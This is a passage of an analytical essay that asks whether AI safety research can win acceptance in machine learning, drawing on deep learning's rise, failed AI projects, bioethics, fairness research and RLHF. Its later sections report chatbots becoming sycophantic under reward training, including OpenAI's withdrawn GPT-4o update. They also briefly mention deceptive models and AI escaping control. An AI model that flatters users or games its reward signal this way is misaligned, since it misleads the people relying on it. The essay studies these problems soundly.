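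So deep learning's apparent advantage was not just a result of how people tested it. Dotan and Milli are still right that a contest cannot settle how much a field should value accuracy. The companies that found neural networks so useful had plenty of data and computers. A clinic with 200 patient records and a duty to explain its decisions could reasonably have ranked the methods differently in 2012, and the network it might borrow today comes from someone who could afford to train it.

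A ranking also becomes hard to revisit, partly because of specialised chips. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that a researcher who wanted to build a Bayesian rival to neural networks for image recognition would also lack the software, know-how and colleagues. Even within neural network research, new methods can look better than they are because their inventors tune them more carefully, and give them more computing power, than the older methods they are compared with. In metric learning, which trains programs to judge how alike two things are, more than a decade of apparent progress mostly disappeared once researchers corrected for these differences.

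### What happened to researchers who did not switch

If the standards changed, people who kept doing what the old standards rewarded should have lost out. Bao and colleagues tested this by following their 5,359 researchers from 2003 to 2022.

To measure how far each researcher had moved, Bao and colleagues looked at every year in which the researcher published at NeurIPS or ICML and compared the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of all the researcher's earlier papers there. A language model called SPECTER2 turned each text into a long list of numbers, so that papers with similar meanings had similar lists. Most researchers had more old papers than new ones, which would have distorted the comparison, so they drew random samples of equal size 1,000 times and averaged the results. They called the similarity persistence, and it averaged 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. A researcher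 who applied a neural network to a problem they had previously worked on in another way would count as having moved.

The measure of impact was a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference in the same year, again from 0 to 100. In simplified form, they estimated

impactᵢₜ = β₁Pᵢₜ + β₂(Pᵢₜ × Aₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ + error.

P is the persistence of researcher i in year t, and A is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The controls cover the researcher's previous impact and the number, standing and familiarity of their co-authors. The terms αᵢ and γₜ account for fixed differences between researchers and between years, so the estimate mostly comes from comparing each researcher with themselves at other times.

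Before 2013, how closely researchers stuck to their earlier work made almost no difference to their citations. From 2013, researchers whose work was 0.1 more similar to their earlier work, on a scale from 0 to 1, published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations.

The penalty is small, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached 2.8 percentile points for the same difference in persistence by 2022. If reviewers and readers had suddenly changed their minds after AlexNet, the penalty would have appeared sooner. The delay is consistent with a gradual change in standards, but equally consistent with deep learning research steadily getting better.

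Prolific researchers adapted more slowly. For each additional paper a researcher had published in the previous year, their new work was about 3 points more similar to their past work. Being highly cited mattered much less, since a citation rank 50 points higher was associated with less than one extra point of similarity. Researchers who worked with long-standing collaborators also changed their work less. The people who published most had the most papers to lose by starting again, so Bao and colleagues do not think their slowness was necessarily stubbornness.

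A matched comparison gives weaker support for the penalty. Bao and colleagues paired researchers who were similar before 2013 on seven characteristics, including output, citations and closeness to deep learning, but differed afterwards in how far they moved. In the 926 pairs, the more persistent researcher published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Bao and colleagues attribute this to the design, which gives each person a single label for the whole decade and ignores changes from year to year. That is a fair explanation, but it means the evidence for the penalty depends on those yearly changes, and nobody has shown that people who stuck to their old work for the whole decade ended up much less influential.

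The main estimate covers only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, because many published too seldom to be measured this way and others left. The number publishing at the two conferences in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, although some decline was inevitable because the group was chosen for having published by 2012. The penalty would be slightly larger if those who left had kept their earlier level of impact, and would disappear if their impact had all dropped to zero, which Bao and colleagues reasonably consider far-fetched.

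A bigger difficulty is that somebody who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and carried on would also score highly on persistence, so a high score does not imply loyalty to the old methods. Researchers whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013, and they seem to have moved slightly less. The people who brought about the reversal were also extremely persistent. If persistence did hurt researchers, it was when they stuck with a method that was losing ground.

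Bao and colleagues also found that working on topics that had gone out of fashion explained about a fifth of the penalty for persistent researchers. They cannot say how much of the rest reflects reviewers' preferences and how much reflects better research. The case for changed standards depends on that distinction, so their results are consistent with that case but do not favour it over the explanations based on scores or computing power.

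### When established scientists stop standing in the way

Better evidence that established people can hold others back comes from the life sciences. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied what happened to research areas after a leading scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader before then.

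A leading scientist's early death has nothing to do with whether their ideas were right, so a rise in outsiders' work afterwards suggests that the scientist's presence had been keeping them out. Bao and colleagues argue that machine learning opened up in a similar way when established researchers' knowledge lost some of its value, even though those researchers stayed in the field. The deep learning case is harder to interpret because the opening came at the same time as a spectacular result.

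That would be good news for a movement that needs to change the field quickly, since it would not have to wait for a generation to retire. But it would need something that made existing expertise less valuable, as AlexNet did to expertise in hand-designed features. A safety method that works does not reduce demand for people who are good at making systems more capable.

### Separate safety venues or the main conferences

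The history of ICLR suggests that AI safety researchers could benefit from a venue of their own, though none of these studies covers where they should publish. Such a venue would give them reviewers who understand the subject and would not reject a paper because its concern is unfamiliar. It would also help newcomers find each other.

A community that judges its own work may come to mistake agreement for evidence. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues raise this kind of concern in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which examines the safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community, and that both draw on shared moral convictions, especially from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They say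 outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims.

Much of this would also have been true of the neural network researchers around 2006, who had their own funder, summer school and private jokes. That did not make them wrong, and they could eventually point to a good score on a test that their opponents had designed. A separate venue poses little risk for safety researchers who can do something similar. When a claim can't be tested this way, as with arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, approval from colleagues who share the researchers' assumptions should count for less.

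Publishing at the main conferences exposes safety work to doubters, and many safety papers already appear there. But publishing alongside other researchers does not necessarily lead to working with them. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. If safety researchers rarely write papers even with people who study AI's other harms, they can hardly expect other researchers to absorb their ideas just because they attend the same conferences.

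Bao and colleagues found that after 2013 the researchers who kept publishing took on more new co-authors, and those with less output at stake moved more readily. This hints that a safety researcher might do better to propose a joint paper to a younger colleague in another area than to try to win over that area's most productive professor. Studies that Bao and colleagues review suggest that grant panels mark down novel proposals while journals can reward novel papers, so someone who moves into safety may find it easier to publish than to get funding.

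The main conferences could also change what they ask of everyone who submits a paper. Dotan and Milli mention a proposal from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that papers should report the computation a result took as well as its accuracy. Reviewers could similarly ask how often a new system does something harmful when users try to make it misbehave. NeurIPS tried a gentler rule in 2020, when it required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and it moved to a checklist the next year. Such a rule reaches people who would never attend a safety workshop, but they can satisfy it with a paragraph and leave their research unchanged. A required measurement is harder to dismiss, provided that reviewers agree on what to measure.

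ICLR's founders could publish at both their own venue and the main ones. All 65 of the researchers who dominated its first programme had published at NeurIPS or ICML in the preceding decade, so the rest of the field already knew their work and had some reason to read the new conference's papers. A safety conference would have a similar advantage if its authors were already known in machine learning. If most of them were known only to each other, it could run for years without the rest of the field paying attention.

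## The view that the precedent does not carry over to safety

AI safety researchers could copy everything that neural network researchers did, including the summer school and the separate conference, and still fail. Other movements in AI did many of the same things without success. Neural networks also gave researchers better results, while safety may require developers to accept worse ones. And safety researchers may not have decades to wait for the field to accept their ideas.

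### Challengers that did not take over

Anyone who looks for lessons in deep learning's rise has started with a movement that succeeded. *Movement Emergence and Success*, which covers social movements in general, calls the habit of studying only major movements a serious problem, because it makes success look more common than it is and hides what produced it. It proposes comparing attempts, most of which fail, or even communities where nobody has tried yet. Frickel told Muehlhauser in 2014 that he too wanted explicitly comparative studies. According to the abstract of their paper, Frickel and Gross had looked at failures as well as successes, so their four conditions suffer less from this problem than a history of deep learning does.

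Many challengers in AI have failed. According to Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI in 1996: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life, which tried to produce intelligent behaviour through simulated evolution and simple robots. Artificial life had an exciting name and the backing of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, but it fizzled.

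Japan's Fifth Generation project was much bigger. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to build a computer with about a thousand parallel processors. It would apply logical rules to stored facts, making between 100 million and a billion inferences per second. According to Koichi Furukawa, one of the researchers, whose account appears in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, a committee held well over a hundred meetings before settling on the design. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for the parts and three for a complete prototype, and MITI later added a year. Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. CIFAR spent less than an eightieth as much on Hinton's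 network over ten years, before adjusting for inflation and exchange rates.

The project had long-term funding, its own institute, visitors from abroad and freedom to change its methods. Its researchers began with Prolog, a programming language based on logic, found that it had no good way to run several processes at once, and replaced it with a language of their own. They also invested in parallel hardware long before graphics processors made it worthwhile for neural networks. American companies and the US Defense Department were worried enough to start large programmes in response.

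In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was fizzling out. According to the story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had moved in another direction, so the ability to stay the course, usually counted among Japan's strengths, had become a liability. The government offered the software free to anyone, but large programs ran only on the project's own machines, and a two-year follow-up project had to adapt the programming tools for ordinary computers.

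Specialists judged the project more favorably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallelism. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign reviewers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Tick had worked at the project's institute, so he was hardly neutral, but he was well placed to notice successes that outsiders missed. The *Times* story itself credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, but there was no rush to hire people who could program inference machines comparable to the competition in 2012 for people who could train deep networks.

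The American project Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, lasted longer. Lenat thought a computer needed common sense before it could learn much by reading, so his staff would write it down by hand in logical form. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the examples that an apple falls if you let go of it and that it is not bigger than a person. The first plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, at about a day's work per paragraph. Cyc would then do more and more of the reading itself. In 2016, its makers said it was ready. Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence.

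Like Hinton, Lenat held to one idea for decades, found patient funders, and ignored fashion. But outsiders could barely test his system, Cyc, because his company kept most of it private and never submitted it to public benchmarks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may be why Cyc's philosophy did not spread. Secrecy can't be the only reason, because rule-based systems also lost in open contests such as DARPA's.

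Some people still think Cyc was right about what AI needs. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that language models produce plausible answers that are not always correct. They want to combine such models with explicit knowledge, so that people can audit every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it. Lenat was defending his life's work, and Marcus is a long-standing critic of deep learning. In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus admits that most young AI researchers have never heard of Cyc, but he insists that somebody still has to do what it attempted. Even if Lenat was right that the field needed systems whose reasoning people can check, that did not make the field adopt his approach. This should worry safety researchers, many of whom want such systems too.

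Years of funding, a committed group and a determined leader were therefore not enough. Neural networks had a public test that their opponents respected, and hardware that millions of people were buying for other reasons. The Fifth Generation project had neither, and its target, a number of logical inferences per second, impressed only people who already wanted to run logic programs. Two hand-picked failures cannot prove that lacking such a test and hardware was the cause, but they make patience look less important than the CIFAR story suggests.

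Given these failures, a safety researcher should expect worse odds than Hinton's history implies, but organising may still be worth attempting. In 2000, a careful observer would probably have counted neural networks among the failures too.

### A better method and a different aim

A vision researcher who switched to neural networks in 2013 got higher accuracy, which conferences already rewarded most. The networks were harder to explain than the old methods, but researchers still gained by switching. By contrast, when a safety measure makes a system slower, more expensive or less willing to do what customers ask, researchers and companies that adopt it give up some of what brings them success, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

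A similar warning comes from a funder that wanted to build up research on AI risk. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields grew, choosing cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research, and found that obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. One case was neoliberalism, the free-market movement, whose backers invested for decades in developing and spreading its ideas. Muehlhauser cautioned that this might work less well for ideas that do not happen to benefit rich funders the way free-market ideas benefited large companies and their owners. Deep learning also gained rich backers who stood to benefit, once Google and others saw what it could do for their products.

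Muehlhauser also found movements that grew without such backers. Environmental and animal advocacy relied mostly on small donors. Much of their work, such as preserving wilderness or campaigning against factory farms, brings its funders no material benefit. But these movements campaign to change laws and public behaviour, so they are a better model for people who want government to block dangerous releases than for people who want to change how researchers train their models.

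The best reply to the sceptics is that machine learning's standards have changed before, including under pressure from outside the field. DARPA's contests forced speech researchers to judge their work by accuracy, though some of them cared more about theories of language. Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared it to "being in first grade again". Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Later papers have largely replaced these graphs with tables of accuracy alone. Researchers' interest in how much data a method needs has risen and fallen, so they could presumably also come to care about how much harm a system does.

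But speech researchers needed DARPA's money. A government grant gives far less leverage over a company that can pay for its own research. So the reply shows that an outsider can impose a new standard on people who depend on that outsider.

An example closer to safety comes from medicine, where outsiders won authority over ethical questions. Until the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades, then raised ethical questions. Most of the profession, according to Muehlhauser, regarded these as a distraction from medicine. Philosophers and theologians took them up full time, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations among others. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s,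 these "bioethicists" had already studied the questions.

Medical training and hospitals soon changed. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in 4.3 per cent of hospitals. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law, and by 1985 the figure was 60 per cent. The surveys may not have counted in the same way, and a committee does not guarantee that patients get better treatment. Still, bioethicists changed what most medical students had to study, and they did so without offering doctors more effective treatments.

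Muehlhauser draws on historian Robert Baker to explain why bioethicists gained authority in America. The American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so judges and officials who wanted guidance looked elsewhere. In Europe, medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists had much less authority. The large AI companies look more like the European societies. They employ safety teams and publish their own safety rules, so a government that wants expert advice can get it from them. Outside safety researchers are more likely to gain authority on questions that these companies neglect or handle badly.

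### Whether safety can wait as long

The 26-year delay between the 1986 backpropagation paper and AlexNet did limited harm. Programs were worse at recognising speech and photographs than they might have been, and some good researchers had unhappy careers. If machine learning is as slow to take up safety research, it may do so only after a catastrophe that the research could have prevented. A 26-year delay from the 2016 publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, would last until 2042. If AI systems capable of escaping human control arrive well before then, the field could change its mind too late.

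This argument assumes that an AI system could do irreversible damage and that such a system could arrive within a few decades. The history of neural networks cannot establish either premise. Someone who rejects either one can view a delay in settling questions about safety much like a delay in settling questions about image recognition.

The 26 years also exaggerate how long it takes to persuade a field. For most of that time neural networks did not clearly outperform their rivals, and once they did, many vision researchers switched within two years. Safety researchers do not have to wait for capable systems, because companies already sell them. They can run an experiment on a current model and publish the result this year.

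A method for controlling a system that can deceive its testers is hard to test properly until such a system exists, and by then developers may be about to release it. Researchers can train a model to behave deceptively and test the method on that, but a sceptic can always object that a genuinely deceptive system would behave differently. The most convincing evidence may therefore come when developers have little time left to act on it.

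Supporters of neural networks could also try a third time, with better computers, after two declines. Researchers can retry a safety method that fails in a laboratory, but they might not get another chance if it fails in a powerful system already in use.

American hospitals set up ethics committees far faster than vision researchers accepted neural networks, which is some reason to rely on rules instead of persuasion for AI safety. But scandals had created much of the demand for bioethics. If governments act on AI only after a disaster, even rules that work quickly will come too late to prevent it. A run of smaller accidents might prompt governments to act sooner.

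### What happened to the winners' aims

Hinton's group won acceptance for neural networks but lost most of its influence over what they were used for. The group had promised CIFAR that it would find out how the brain learns. Some researchers still use neural networks to study the brain, but few of the companies that adopted them had any reason to care whether brains work the same way.

Control of AI research moved towards large companies, which Koch and Peterson argue had less reason to explore other approaches. Hinton's career shows that a founder's wishes may later count for little. According to Communications of the ACM, he left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. In 2017 Google, by then his employer, took on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use image recognition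 on drone footage. It decided not to renew the contract after thousands of employees protested. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Safety research could likewise become mainstream without achieving its main aim. Companies might adopt the techniques that make products more pleasant to use, hire their inventors, and lose interest in the harder problem those inventors set out to solve. Universities and conferences would honour safety research while companies still released systems that safety researchers thought dangerous.

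The concentration of AI development has one advantage for safety, which is that campaigners and regulators have only a few companies to deal with. A rule with penalties would also still bind those companies after its advocates had moved on. Hinton's group never tried to make rules about how others used neural networks, so its loss of control is little evidence of whether such rules would work.

### Fairness research as a closer comparison

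Research on fairness in machine learning asks whether systems treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Like safety research, it began as a complaint about what machine learning does to people. Its supporters held a workshop at NIPS in 2014 and by 2018 had their own conference, now called FAccT. Laws on fairness soon followed. If the sceptics are right that an aim is harder to spread than a method, fairness research should have gained much more recognition than influence on ordinary machine learning work.

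The clearest success concerned software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of members of parliament from six countries. The products were wrong on at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies had since released new versions, which lowered the error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, were wrong on 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

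Public embarrassment evidently worked, but mainly on the companies that the researchers had named. Those three companies also gave up little by responding, because the changes made their products more accurate overall, which customers wanted anyway. Their response therefore does not show what companies will do when fairness would reduce their products' accuracy or sales.

Ordinary research seems to have changed less. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Only 15 per cent explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed how it might do harm. The study shows that several years of workshops had very little effect on the field's highly cited papers, but the later papers in the sample came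 out just as the fairness conference was starting, so it does not cover what happened afterwards.

Legislation produced patchy results too. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary, and notify candidates about the tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Many of the other employers may have broken no law, since some may not have used such tools and the law gives employers much discretion to decide whether theirs count. But that discretion also makes it nearly impossible for an outsider to tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law.

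The history of fairness research therefore partly supports the sceptics. The field gained conferences and led to laws within about a decade, less time than vision researchers took to accept neural networks, but the conferences and laws did not reliably change what people did. A safety law that let each developer decide whether its system was dangerous enough to be covered would have the same weakness as New York's law.

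Companies may nonetheless have more reason to care about safety than about fairness. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects is usually not the customer who bought it, whereas a system that escapes control could ruin the company that built it. The fear of being beaten to market, however, discourages caution. Outsiders could also test the face-analysis products because those products were on sale, but they cannot embarrass a company over a dangerous system that it is still developing in private.

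## Whether safety work gives the field something it already wants

The fairer face-analysis products were also more accurate, which suited the companies that sold them. AI safety research would spread more easily if it too gave researchers and companies something they wanted anyway. The main test of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers helped develop. Within a few years it was a standard part of training chatbots, although no law or conference required it. People who work on safety still disagree about whether this was a victory for them.

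### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Writing the rule that sets the reward is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task such as cleaning a table, and a careless rule may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this difficulty with the worry that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human values. It proposed learning the rule from people's choices.

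In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called it a tie or passed, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network called the reward model learned to give behaviour scores that predicted these choices, while a second network learned to act in ways that earned high scores. The contractors then compared clips of the second network's latest behaviour. They judged less than 1 per cent of what it did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward rule for by hand.

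The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two clips or two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g = r(A) − r(B).

If the reward model scores one answer 2.5 and another 1.5, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that a person will prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. A gap of 2 would make it 88 per cent. Elo chess ratings work the same way, with a gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 points.

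The researchers fit the scores by minimizing −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training changes the scores more when the prediction was wrong.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and had learned to predict text from the internet, but this did not make it good at following instructions. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to fix this and called the result InstructGPT.

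They began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting gave the reward model many comparisons to learn from. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase

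r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this last stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. Without it, the language model could drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates because nobody has compared anything like it.

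The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They chose the full-sized InstructGPT over GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. These prompts resembled what OpenAI's customers sent, so the commercial value would have been clear to the company.

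InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the last stage, though InstructGPT still lagged on a few tests. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that people might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that a tax would encourage the use of unaligned models.

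In 2022, RLHF mostly gave OpenAI's customers the part of alignment they were paying for, which was helpfulness. It also made the model more truthful, which both customers and safety researchers wanted. But when a user asked for something harmful, the contractors who supplied the training data put helpfulness first, although they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The finished model usually followed instructions even if the result could hurt someone. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

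### What has changed in the method since

Developers have since replaced parts of the process and added others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Solving this for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers, so a developer can substitute β log(π/π₀) for r in the preference formula and train the language model directly on people's choices.

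Some developers also have an AI system make the comparisons, following written principles, because human judges are slow and expensive. For mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of software tests can often supply the reward instead of preference comparisons.

A current chatbot may combine several of these. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The original method is now one part of a mix, but training language models on judgments of their answers has lasted much better than Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining.

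### The argument over whether safety won

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with this approach. He wanted to get a basic version working so that people could study how it failed. More ambitious proposals also needed the same methods. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge assess answers they couldn't check alone. The systems have to learn from the judge's scarce verdicts.

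Some of Christiano's readers thought RLHF had mainly helped companies sell AI. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT ran on a considerably better model than GPT-3 and introduced it to a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed highly capable AI by one to four weeks.

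Much of this disagreement is about how much better RLHF is than imitation. Christiano's critic cited Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. Sydney became notorious for its hostility to users, but the critic was relying on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The InstructGPT study offers better evidence. Its contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time over a model that had only imitated written demonstrations, which is the same odds as a reward gap of 1 gives. This substantial improvement supports the critic, although the study measured what paid contractors liked, not what would have sold.

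Christiano is more convincing when he says that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. A cheap method that makes people prefer a small model to one a hundred times its size would soon have been discovered. The critic replied that, in that case, alignment researchers' work on RLHF didn't help safety either, since RLHF would have existed without them. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal. But this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two, companies got a better product and safety researchers got a working system to study that much earlier. Whether this did more good than harm depends on how well safety researchers used the time, which nobody in the thread could measure.

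### Answers that please

Another charge is that RLHF teaches models to say what people like to hear. There was a hint of this in 2022, when InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues thought this happened because the training data contained too few questions with false premises. Researchers now use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs, even wrong ones.

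Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. They start from the exact solution that DPO also uses. Suppose that a user believes something false, that the starting model agrees with such users 20 per cent of the time and corrects them 80 per cent of the time, and that the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point higher than every correction. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by e^(1/β):

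| β (strength of the penalty for drifting) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

With a 1-point gap, judges choose the agreeable answer only 73 per cent of the time, but training with a weak penalty makes the model agree 93 per cent of the time. If the starting model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 0.5 would have raised this to just 7 per cent, so a model that already gives the right answer with confidence loses less accuracy in training.

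Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without further training. In the same example, if a program draws four answers and shows the user the top one, that answer agrees with the user 59 per cent of the time.

The problem comes from the scores. If judges reliably preferred corrections, the same mathematics would make the model more honest. Shapira and colleagues found that the scores in their experiments often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. However, a developer who wants to do this only when the user is mistaken needs a way to identify those cases.

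OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project and had since left the company, called any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

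OpenAI's explanation takes some of the blame off the original form of RLHF, because there the reward comes from contractors who follow written instructions and take time over their rankings, rather than from users pressing a button mid-conversation. But the button is cheaper, and it measures something a company with hundreds of millions of users would like to know.

How the update got past OpenAI's checks is more worrying for safety. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a release even when users are happy.

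Keeping that promise may make a model less popular with users. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A company that removes sycophancy may therefore give better advice but get lower ratings.

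Companies have not given in to this pressure entirely. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which somebody describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. According to *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a report from Bulgaria's public broadcaster BNT, the chatbots objected nine times out of ten and were more likely to agree in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer, whereas real conversations can be much longer. The report adds that Google's newest Gemini model still misses Google's own target for sycophancy.

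### Alignment work that AI systems can do

RLHF spread partly because it took few resources. Some newer research aims to make many other alignment fixes take fewer resources too, by having AI systems find them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a program that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) with little human help. A larger study, also from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and its fellowship programme, followed in August 2026.

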